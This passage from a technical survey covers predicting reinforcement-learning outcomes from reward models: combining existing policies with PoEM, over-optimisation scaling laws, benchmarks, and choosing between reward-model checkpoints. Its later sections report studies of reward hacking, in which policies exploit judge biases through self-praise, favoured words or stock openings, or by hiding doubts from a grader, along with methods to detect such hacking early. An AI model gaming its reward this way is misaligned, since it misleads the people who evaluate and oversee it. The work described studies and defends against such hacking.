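2. Take a few hundred prompts with several responses each. Score every response with the new reward, and compute every existing policy's log-ratio for it. Subtract each prompt's mean from all these numbers, which removes the unknown $\log Z(x)$.
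3. Fit the weights by regression on part of this calibration set:

$$\hat\alpha=\arg\min_\alpha\;\lVert\tilde r-\beta\tilde\Phi\alpha\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$$

where $\tilde r$ contains the centred scores, and $\tilde\Phi$ has a row for each response and a column for each policy. The last term discourages large weights.

4. Compute the coverage score on the prompts left out of the fit:

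$$\text{coverage}=1-\frac{\lVert\tilde r_{\text{val}}-\beta\tilde\Phi_{\text{val}}\hat\alpha\rVert^2}{\lVert\tilde r_{\text{val}}\rVert^2}$$

5. Generate responses one token at a time from the combined policy:

$$\log\pi_{\text{PoEM}}(y_t\mid h_t)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)+\gamma\sum_k\hat\alpha_k\,\phi_k(h_t,y_t)+\text{constant}$$

where $h_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the combination.

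Coverage is 1 when the existing policies' log-ratios reproduce the new reward perfectly, and 0 when they do no better than giving every response to a prompt the same score. Coverage has to be measured on new prompts because a small calibration set is easy to fit. In the three-response example, for any reward there is a pair of weights that fits it.

In the experiments with combined rewards and GRPO, the calibration set had 1,808 responses, while each RL run scored about 14,300. Having fewer responses to score matters most when scoring is slow or takes a lot of compute, as with a very large reward model or a human rater.

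Choosing one token at a time only approximates the formula for whole responses, because it ignores how each choice affects the rest of the response. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the effect of this approximation on three combined rewards. The approximation and the whole-response formula differed by 0.6 to 2.7 nats per response, but their average rewards differed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. The approximation was closer than the whole-response formula to the policy that RL produced.

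### Correcting for lost reward scale

The combination formula assumes that training reaches the optimal policy for the reward as given. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that in practice PPO and GRPO optimise only approximations of the objective that defines this policy, and GRPO also discards the reward's scale. According to *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), GRPO with very large groups reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the standardised reward. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive a reweighting that isn't exponential. In both analyses, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the final policy.

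As a result, a weighted average of GRPO policies is too timid. GRPO pushes a policy about equally hard whatever its reward, including when the reward is a mixture. But when PoEM averages policies that moved in different directions, part of the movement cancels out. Hamidieh and colleagues restore it by setting the strength to

$$\gamma_{\text{geom}}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k|\alpha_k|\,\lVert\tilde\phi_k\rVert^2}}{\big\lVert\sum_k\alpha_k\tilde\phi_k\big\rVert}$$

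where $\tilde\phi_k$ contains policy $k$'s centred log-ratios, and the absolute weights add up to 1. The top is the typical size of a single policy's log-ratios, and the bottom is the size of the combination. For four unrelated policies with equal weights and log-ratios of equal size, $\gamma_{\text{geom}}$ is 2. For identical policies it is 1. DPO needs the same correction because it uses only the order of two responses. The PPO runs kept the reward's scale, so they used $\gamma=1$.

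### Results on combined rewards

All the language experiments used Qwen3-0.6B as the reference policy and trained it through adapters, which are small sets of added weights. One group of 20 policies was trained with GRPO on simple text formulas, such as readability, vocabulary diversity and sentence length. A second group was trained with DPO on the same formulas. Other policies were trained with PPO on public reward models.

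For each combined reward, Hamidieh and colleagues also ran the actual training and measured how much of its gain PoEM recovered:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{r(\pi_{\text{PoEM}})-r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{r(\pi_{\text{trained}})-r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $r(\pi)$ is a policy's average score under the new reward. The table gives the median error, which is the distance between recovery and 1. The single policy is the one trained on the reward with the largest weight in the mixture.

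| Existing policies | Combined rewards | PoEM, fitted weights | PoEM, true weights | Single policy | Best-of-16 | Second training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text formulas, GRPO | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 20 text formulas, DPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 4 reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – |
| ArmoRM's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, PPO | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.22 | – |

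The predictions are good, especially for reward models, but the comparison with a second run covers only nine of the GRPO mixtures and six of the DPO ones. On the nine GRPO mixtures, PoEM with the true weights had the same median error as the second run, 0.12, although the second run was closer on six of them. The true weights are unavailable for a new reward model. With fitted weights, the error for the GRPO policies was more than twice that of a second run and slightly higher than that of the single policy.

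A policy can earn the same reward as the trained policy with quite different responses, so the study also measured KL divergence from the trained policy. With the true weights, PoEM was closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was for all 43 mixtures trained with GRPO or PPO, but for only 13 of the 32 trained with DPO. DPO's results were unstable, since a second run was only slightly closer to the first than the reference policy was.

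### Predicting an 8B reward model from smaller ones

A more realistic test used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model that scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2. Hamidieh and colleagues trained five policies on smaller reward models from the same family, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and scores of 61 to 76. Combining these policies recovered all of the reward gained by training on the 8B model. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination was also closer to the policy trained on the 8B model than the policy from a second RL run on that model was.

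Much of this success is explained by how similar the reward models are. The smaller ones learned from the same preference data as the 8B one, and the best of them alone explained 84% of the variation in its scores within prompts. All five together explained 87%. The combination put most of its weight on the policy trained on the 3B reward model and the rest on one trained on a 4B model. Each of these two policies reached the reward on its own, but their combination was closer than either to the policy trained on the 8B model.

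Nine policies trained on reward models from other groups predicted the trained policy less well. Combined, they recovered 60% of the gain, less than the 70% from best-of-16. Pooling all 14 policies recovered 88%, which was worse than the 3B policy alone, so adding loosely related policies can make the prediction worse. All of these results come from a single target reward model.

### Rewards outside the existing set

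PoEM can work even if a new reward is not a mixture of old ones, as long as the existing policies can reproduce the change that training on it would make to the policy. There is some evidence that different rewards change policies in similar ways. The 20 GRPO policies had almost unrelated weight changes, but their log-ratios on responses from the reference policy varied in only about six independent directions. Part of what they shared was a change in response length.

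Measuring overlap on the reference policy's responses overstates how alike the trained policies are. For ten policies trained on varied public reward models, the number of independent directions was 2.8 on the reference policy's responses and 6.1 on the trained policies' own responses.

To test PoEM on unfamiliar rewards, Hamidieh and colleagues left out each policy in turn and predicted it from the others in its group. They called a reward covered if its coverage was above 0.3. All ten reward models fell below that threshold, so for them "covered" means the half with the higher coverage. The table gives the median recovery and the number of predictions that were closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was.

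| Existing policies | Recovery, covered | Recovery, not covered | Closer, covered | Closer, not covered | Rank correlation of coverage with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text formulas, GRPO | 0.55 | 0.22 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 11 | −0.79 |
| 20 text formulas, DPO | 0.69 | 0.29 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 11 | −0.71 |
| 10 reward models, PPO | 0.60 | 0.43 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −0.81 |

Across the three groups, 16 of the 23 covered predictions were closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was, compared with 8 of the 27 uncovered ones. Checking coverage can therefore warn of a poor prediction before any responses are generated from the combination. But even covered predictions typically missed 30% to 45% of the gain. Increasing the strength $\gamma$ helped with covered rewards but did little for uncovered ones, since a larger $\gamma$ can't add a direction that none of the policies has.

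Coverage is less dependable for reward models than the table suggests. The rank correlation of −0.81 with recovery comes from a modified score that compares only responses written by the same policy. This version was chosen before the predictions were generated, so it wasn't picked to fit the results, but the original score's correlation was only 0.45 in absolute value. The same coverage value can also mean different things in different groups. For the four reward models in the combined-reward tests, coverage was close to zero, yet PoEM recovered 56% to 83% of the gain. A developer would have to calibrate coverage on their own policies before deciding which predictions to trust.

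### Ranking reward models with PoEM

To rank reward models, a developer would build a predicted policy for each one, have an independent judge grade the responses, and compare the grades. The judge is essential because recovery measures proxy reward. A recovery of 1 shows only that the predicted policy scores as high on the reward model as a policy trained with RL would, which can happen even if the reward model is bad. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest using PoEM to preview a reward before training on it, but they didn't test whether such previews rank reward models by ground truth reward.

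For the ten varied reward models, PoEM recovered a median of 56% of the gain. One of the paper's baselines gives the other nine policies equal weights, which uses no information about the new reward model. It recovered 50% and was about as close to the trained policy. Most of what PoEM predicted correctly was therefore common to all the policies. This is a reason to doubt that PoEM can rank reward models, because a ranking depends on the differences between the policies.

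Uneven recovery could also change how the candidates rank. Suppose RL would raise ground truth reward by 0.50 with reward model A, which is uncovered, and by 0.40 with B, which is covered. If the prediction captures the median share of each gain, 43% for uncovered reward models and 60% for covered ones, the predicted gains are 0.215 for A and 0.24 for B. B would rank above A only because the existing policies cover it better.

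The tests also leave out the reward models that a developer most needs to reject. In two of the PPO runs, the policy exploited its reward, so the researchers replaced the final policy with the checkpoint from step 100. They also screened the ten policies trained on varied reward models. They rejected any that an outside judge scored well below the reference policy on harmless prompts, or that had developed an obvious habit such as adding emoji to most responses. These choices make sense when building a set of policies to combine, but they mean no one has tested whether PoEM predicts reward hacking.

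This method is especially likely to miss rare exploits. Hamidieh and colleagues prove that if the combined log-ratios match the new reward to within $\varepsilon$ on every response, up to a constant for each prompt, the whole-response version of the combination falls short of the best possible objective value by at most $2\varepsilon$. But coverage is an average over sampled responses, so it can miss a rare overrated response, just as a reward distance can. If none of the existing policies had learned to produce that response, their log-ratios for it would be near zero. The predicted policy would then almost never produce it, and the judge would not detect the exploit.

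*Lever* (2026) also reuses trained policies, but it ranks the combinations without running them. It trains a regression model to predict a policy's return from a numerical description of its behaviour. A similar predictor for reward models would need ground truth grades for many earlier policies, and few developers have such grades.

PoEM's main drawback is that it needs a set of earlier RL runs that all start from the same reference policy and ideally use the same KL penalty and similar prompts. A developer who moves to a new reference policy has to rebuild the set. Many RL runs also omit the KL penalty, which the theory requires. Generating a response means running the reference policy and every policy in the combination for each token, although PoEM keeps at most eight policies for reward models outside the set. A developer with no suitable policies can instead use best-of-16, which required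 no earlier training and recovered slightly more of the reward on the ten reward models (60%). Once the policies exist, each new reward model needs only a calibration set and some graded responses, but the evidence so far comes from a 0.6-billion-parameter policy writing responses of at most 512 tokens.

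## Predicting when further optimisation does harm

Training against a flawed reward model can improve a policy for a while and then make it worse. Lambert describes typical results of this over-optimisation: stock openings such as "Certainly!", long and confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Predicting when the harm will begin with each reward model would help a developer choose between reward models and decide when to stop training.

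### How true quality rises and falls

The standard account comes from the gold-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, who optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes, trained on up to 90,000 comparisons. For RL they used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. They then fitted the gain in ground truth reward, in standard deviations of the gold score, with one formula for each method:

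$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

In both, $a$ mainly sets the early gain and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $b$ to the reward model's errors on responses unlike its training data.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-N formula on results up to N = 1,000, and the formula then predicted results up to N = 60,000. The RL formula has weaker support because the researchers settled on it after trying several forms on their data. It also has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for proxy reward.

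Setting the slope of the RL formula to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

### When the early leader loses

Suppose reward model X has $a=1.0$ and $b=0.4$, and Y has $a=0.8$ and $b=0.25$.

| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | True gain with X | True gain with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.25 |
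| 3.8 | 14 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 1.91 |
| 9 | 81 | 1.09 | 2.26 |

X leads until $d$ reaches 3.8 and peaks soon afterwards. Y peaks near $d=9$, by which point X has lost 40% of its best gain. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ was roughly proportional to training time. A trial that stops at $d=2$ therefore covers about a fifth of the run to $d=9$, and a developer who relies on it will pick X, the wrong reward model. The selection regret is 52% if the developer trains with X to the end, and about 20% if they stop training at X's peak.

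A KL penalty wouldn't rescue X. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, ground truth reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, and the penalty acted like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

The two curves cross because X and Y have different values of $a$. When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the reward model, a single value of $a$ fitted all the RL runs. Curves with the same $a$ cross only at $d=1$, so a short trial that runs past that point would rank such reward models correctly for the rest of the run. Curves are more likely to cross when the reward models differ in training data or method.

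Raychev and colleagues observed the ratings of two policies cross during training. They trained one against a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge that they had fine-tuned, and the other against the same judge before fine-tuning. The first policy peaked at 803 Elo but fell to 501 by step 460, when the second was at 542. The fine-tuned judge is therefore better for a developer who can stop at the peak, but worse for one who must train for 460 steps. The final gap is small, though, and comes from one run with each judge.

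### Estimating the two coefficients

Dividing the RL formula by $d$ gives a straight line in $\log d$, $R/d=a-b\log d$, so two measurements of ground truth reward are enough in principle to find $a$ and $b$. For X, gains of 1.00 at $d=1$ and 1.445 at $d=2$ give the right values. But if the second measurement is 0.05 too high, the predicted peak moves from $d=4.5$ to 5.7, and if it is 0.05 too low, the peak moves to 3.6. The range between these two predictions is 13 to 33 nats of KL divergence. A usable estimate therefore needs several accurate measurements, some of them well away from the start, so each candidate needs a partial RL run, as with other learning-curve forecasts.

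Among reward models that differ only in size, $b$ falls smoothly as size increases, roughly in line with the logarithm of size, so a developer could measure it for small reward models and extrapolate to larger ones. Gao and colleagues, who reported this, found no equally regular pattern for the amount of training data. They also saw weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and data. Held-out loss would then be an easily measured predictor, but Wen and colleagues later found that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to very different over-optimisation.

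A smaller policy might help to locate the peak, after which further optimisation does harm. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They compared only these two sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tackle the missing rule for data. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that

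$$\text{true gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond $K\approx\log(pM)$, the data can't support further improvement. A hundred times more data raises this limit by only 4.6 nats.

To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well in several cases. They used best-of-N and reweighted samples, and left policy training for future work. The rule is also hard to turn into a training limit because $p$ is unknown. With 100,000 comparisons, the formula gives 12.2 nats for $p=1$ and 5.3 for $p=0.001$.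 It gives the same limit for any two reward models trained on the same number of comparisons, so it can't rank them.

### A benchmark built around over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turn the best-of-N curves into a single number. They fit one curve, $f$, to the true reward and another, $g$, to the proxy reward, then compare the area between them with the area under the true one:

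$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the same distance as $d$, and $k$ is the largest value tested. A $\gamma$ of 0 means that proxy reward matches true reward at every level of optimisation. If $f=x(1-0.3x)$, $g=x(1-0.1x)$ and $k=2.4$, then $\gamma$ is 0.62.

Kim and colleagues measured $\gamma$ for 14 reward models on mathematics problems, with correct answers as the true reward. It explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results ($r^2>0.7$). It also closely matched best-of-64 results, but that is less impressive because $\gamma$ comes from best-of-N sampling. Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 forward passes for each reward model, so they looked for a small test set that would predict it. They tried 16 designs, six of which appear below with the $r^2$ between scores on each design and $\gamma$ for one policy.

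| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | What counts as success | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a human | One by an early GPT-4 without RLHF | Correct scores higher | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by an early GPT-4 without RLHF | Correct scores higher | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a random model | Correct scores higher | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by random models | Correct beats all nine | 0.94 |
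| Three by random models | Three by random models | Every correct one beats every wrong one | 0.94 |
| Three by random models | Three by random models | Average over the nine pairs | 0.89 |

The first row describes the design of RewardBench's mathematics test. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens and its model solutions 407, so a reward model could separate right from wrong by length or style alone. Drawing the answers from many models removes that shortcut, and using several wrong answers makes a reward model less likely to succeed by luck.

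The benchmark design that best predicted $\gamma$ did not best predict PPO results. One design with an $r^2$ of about 0.9 with $\gamma$ had an $r^2$ of 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against designing a benchmark to maximise its correlation with $\gamma$, which depends on the optimisation method and its settings. With at most 14 reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance. The warning is still sensible, because $\gamma$ covers only about 6 nats of best-of-N optimisation and PPO can optimise much further.

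### GRPO, generative judges and rubrics

The rise and fall also appears with newer algorithms and other kinds of reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions. The reward came from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and a language model called the verifier checked which criteria each response met. One set of runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models evaluated the results.

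With the weak verifier, training reward kept rising, but the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. A simple test would have been enough to choose correctly between the two verifiers, because on the starting policy's medical answers the strong one agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria and the weak one on 83%. The test wouldn't have shown how the weak verifier's errors would build up. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria on which the policy had newly earned credit. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training.

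Even with the strong verifier, only judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the starting policy. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, and the rubric rewarded completeness. Whether training had gone too far therefore depended on how the researchers defined quality.

Studies disagree about whether generative judges are safer when they reason. Raychev and colleagues found that policies trained with Thinking judges fell an average of 130 Elo from their peaks, compared with 60 for those trained with Answer-Only judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead reports severe reward hacking with judges that don't reason and steady improvement with judges that do. In each study, the judges that did better were of the same kind as the gold judge, so shared preferences may explain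 part of both results.

The second study also found a curve that doesn't fit Gao and colleagues' formula. With reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. A short trial would have missed most of the gain. The late rise could be a real improvement, or the policies could have learned a strategy that the gold judge also scores too highly.

True reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists cases in which it rises throughout, falls from the beginning, or falls and then recovers. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a policy trained with GRPO on legal questions showed the familiar rise and fall, but the fall came largely because the policy switched towards declining to answer. A smooth curve fitted before such a switch cannot predict it.

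### Exploits that only training finds

A test on the starting policy's responses can help estimate the early gain, $a$, but it provides little information about $b$, because the starting policy may not yet produce the responses that cause the later decline. Best-of-N has the same limitation, as the comparison with RL showed.

RL can reach those responses through a series of small changes. Suppose a reward model adds a little to the score for every phrase of self-praise. Ten such phrases would ruin an answer, even though one may do no harm. Suppose also that the starting policy uses an average of 0.5 such phrases per response, following a Poisson distribution. Among 16,000 responses, the highest number in any one is typically five, and a response with ten has a probability of about one in six billion. If each stage of training multiplies a response's probability by $e$ for every phrase it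 contains, the average rises from 0.5 to 1.4, then to 3.7, then to 10. After three stages, more than half of the responses contain ten or more phrases, although the policy never had to produce an extremely unlikely response.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such flaws by giving a language model judge a known bias, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. They then trained Qwen3-4B against this judge with GRPO. On an instruction-following dataset, hacking began at step 116 for favoured words, step 301 for a particular format and step 478 for self-praise, so a 100-step trial on that dataset would have revealed none of the flaws. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, hacking never began.

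The order in which the runs began hacking was partly predictable. Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio showing whether the rewarded habit appeared more often in good responses than in poor ones. Across the six runs with hacking, those with a higher ratio tended to begin hacking earlier (Spearman correlation −0.83). Habits that accompany good answers spread early because training reinforces both together. However, a developer can calculate the ratio only for a bias they already suspect.

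Some failures are visible only when many responses are compared. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the Answer-Only judge's best policy opened with the same line, yet the gold judge rated this policy above the one trained with the Thinking judge.

### Looking for exploits early

A gap between proxy and ground truth reward does not by itself show reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge grade the policy every 20 steps. It points out that a constant bias in a judge shifts the whole curve but can't make true quality fall while proxy reward rises. Average scores can also hide disagreements between proxy and gold scores on the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training, so *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the full distributions of both scores.

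Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten responses to each test prompt while shown the rubric. They then measure the gap between the average log probability per token that the policy gives these responses with the rubric and without it. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas training reward peaked at or near the end. An error of 100 steps is large when the weak verifier's benchmark score peaked at step 200, but the gap still reveals a problem that training reward doesn't. The method needs a written rubric, so it doesn't work directly for a reward model that outputs only a number.

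Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for an earlier sign in coding tasks. They probe whether the policy can tell which answers the tests would accept and where acceptance differs from correctness. This ability predicted when hacking would start and how severe it would be, while visible hacking was still rare. It is also relevant to Gao and colleagues' warning that their formulas might fail once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model.

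These signals all require a run in progress. *SimHack* predicts when hacking will start before the target run begins, but it needs earlier RL runs in the same environment. It sorts responses to each coding problem into correct, hacking and other, and uses the earlier runs to learn how rewarding one kind of response changes the probabilities of all three. After fitting on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, it predicted when half of a 4-billion-parameter policy's responses would be hacks. The median error was 11%, and its ranking of eight training recipes had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the true ranking. The starting policy's hacking rate was not enough to predict the timing, since some policies that hacked more at first took longer to reach 50% hacks. The method suits choosing between recipes with the same reward and a known exploit. A new reward model with unknown flaws would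 need its own detector and probably its own earlier runs.

A developer can also search for exploits directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes stress tests that make controlled changes to a policy's outputs to see whether irrelevant features affect the score. Adding ten phrases of self-praise to existing answers, for instance, would expose the flaw in the earlier example. This test would take only a few forward passes, but the developer would have to think of trying it.

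*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) automates the search. One language model performs a task under a set of instructions. Another reads the responses and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions to earn more reward. The highest-scoring instructions often describe the exploit in plain words. In a word puzzle, the exploit was to stop admitting doubts about the answer, because the grader read them and might mark the answer wrong. RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model performing the task as prompt optimisation did.

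This could become a test for reward models that takes little compute. A developer would optimise instructions against each candidate, then rank the candidates by whether an independent judge found that quality rose with the score. No published study appears to have compared such a ranking with the results of RL. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without step-by-step reasoning, and in most runs they told the optimiser to look for them. An exploit that is hard to put into words, such as a string of rare tokens with an unusually high score, might appear only in training.

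## Choosing between checkpoints of one reward model run

Most tests described so far compare reward models that differ in base model, data or deliberate flaws. Checkpoints from one training run share their base model and data, so they are much more alike. A predictor that separates good public reward models from poor ones may be too imprecise to rank 20 checkpoints of the same model.

### How checkpoints differ

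Many developers avoid the choice by following a fixed rule. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* follows earlier work in training reward models for one epoch. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) trains until accuracy on held-out comparisons stops rising, usually after one or two epochs. In a separate five-epoch run, accuracy hadn't fallen significantly by the end.

Malik and colleagues trained reward models in five set-ups for one, two and three epochs. Within each set-up, the best and worst scores on RewardBench 2 differed by 1.1 to 5.8 points. By contrast, the 17 reward models in their PPO experiment scored between 6.1 and 72.9.

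Held-out loss and accuracy can favour different checkpoints. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) notes that held-out loss can rise after one epoch. If a checkpoint orders 75% of pairs correctly and the two scores in every pair differ by 2, its average loss is 0.63. If further training doubles every score, accuracy stays at 75% but the loss rises to 1.02, because the gaps in the wrongly ordered pairs double too. The doubled scores would also speed up training under RLOO, but not under GRPO.

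Scores can also drift without affecting RLOO or GRPO, which cancel any shift shared by all the responses to a prompt. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that longer training raised a reward model's scores but left the gap between preferred and rejected responses largely unchanged.

### Why correlations shrink among similar candidates

A correlation measured on a varied group of reward models overstates how well the predictor will rank similar ones. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the correlation is $c$ in the varied group, and the predictor's values have only $u$ times as much spread in the narrower group, the expected correlation there is

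$$c'=\frac{cu}{\sqrt{1-c^2+c^2u^2}}$$

To see why, we can scale the RL results in the varied group to have a standard deviation of 1. The part that the predictor explains then has a standard deviation of $c$, and the rest has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Narrowing the group shrinks the first standard deviation to $cu$ but leaves the second unchanged.

| Correlation in the varied group | Half the spread | 30% of the spread | 10% of the spread |
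|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The middle row uses the correlation of 0.77 that Frick and colleagues found between accuracy and Chatbot Arena scores. That correlation would fall to about 0.34 among checkpoints whose accuracy is only 30% as spread out as that of the reward models in their study.

The formula assumes a linear relationship between the predictor and the RL results, with the same line and the same scatter around it in the narrower group. Checkpoints may break these assumptions. They share a base model and data, which removes some causes of scatter, so the true correlation could be higher than the formula predicts. But accuracy gained late in training may not help RL the way accuracy gained from better data does, so the correlation could instead be lower, or even negative.

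Malik and colleagues' results show that the formula can be far off. Among the 12 reward models with the same lineage as the policy and matching prompts, RewardBench 2 scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with PPO results. Leaving out the three with reversed labels cuts the spread of scores to 31% of its original value. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.51, but the actual correlation is −0.26. Nine reward models are too few to show that the relation is negative. The more likely explanation is that the relation isn't linear, since PPO results stop improving once a reward model is reasonably good.

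### Reward models stopped at different points

Only two studies appear to have run RL with reward models saved or stopped at several points in training. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to ambiguous questions. They started each reward model from Longformer, a small language model built for long texts, and varied the models' accuracy by changing the number of training steps.

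| Task | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

Chen and colleagues used these reward models to train T5 language models of three sizes with PPO, then scored the policies with a separate evaluator for each task. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. They suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, but didn't test this directly.

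The finding is weaker than the paper's title implies. The evaluators were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test, so part of the difference between policies could come from the evaluators' mistakes. The listed settings include only one random seed, and picking the best of many single runs tends to select lucky ones. If 15 reward models were equally useful, the most accurate would come first by chance only one time in 15.

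The best reward models also had no consistent pattern in their rewards that a developer could use to choose a checkpoint. The best reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Its average reward was higher for relevance and factuality and lower for completeness.

In the second study, Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge every 50 steps during its training and used seven checkpoints to train policies with online DPO. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 checkpoint trained a better policy than the step-300 one. The result comes from one run per checkpoint, and another learned judge provided the ground truth. These checkpoints also differ more than most, since their accuracies span 23 points.

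Raychev and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on how DPO uses a judge's verdicts. A wrong verdict changes the policy's update a lot on some pairs and very little on others. The judge also sees each pair in both orders, and training drops the pair if the two verdicts cancel out, so switching checkpoints can change which pairs the policy learns from. A later checkpoint could therefore make fewer mistakes overall but more harmful ones. They didn't measure either effect.

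### Reward models trained for different numbers of epochs

Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment includes four pairs of reward models whose listed settings differ only in the number of epochs. In each cell, the first result is for the model trained for fewer epochs.

| Base model and data | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 after RL, both datasets | 1, 2 | 64.8, 68.7 | 51.7, 52.4 | 59.9, 59.8 |
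| Tulu 3 SFT, Tulu data, low learning rate | 2, 3 | 60.0, 59.9 | 52.2, 51.2 | 60.1, 59.6 |
| Tulu 3 SFT, Tulu data, high learning rate | 1, 3 | 55.6, 49.8 | 51.5, 48.0 | 60.7, 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 SFT, Skywork data | 1, 2 | 65.6, 66.7 | 49.2, 50.0 | 58.5, 57.0 |

The reward model with less training produced the better policy in all four pairs, but four differences would all point the same way by chance one time in eight. Two other reward models in the experiment have identical listed settings, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap of 0.8. Only the last pair in the table has a larger gap. RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 each ranked the reward model that produced the better policy higher in two of the four pairs, which is no better than guessing.

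Reward models with almost the same held-out loss can still differ in how well they withstand optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared several such models, each with 44 million parameters. The one with the highest loss did not over-optimise in best-of-N sampling, while some with lower losses did.

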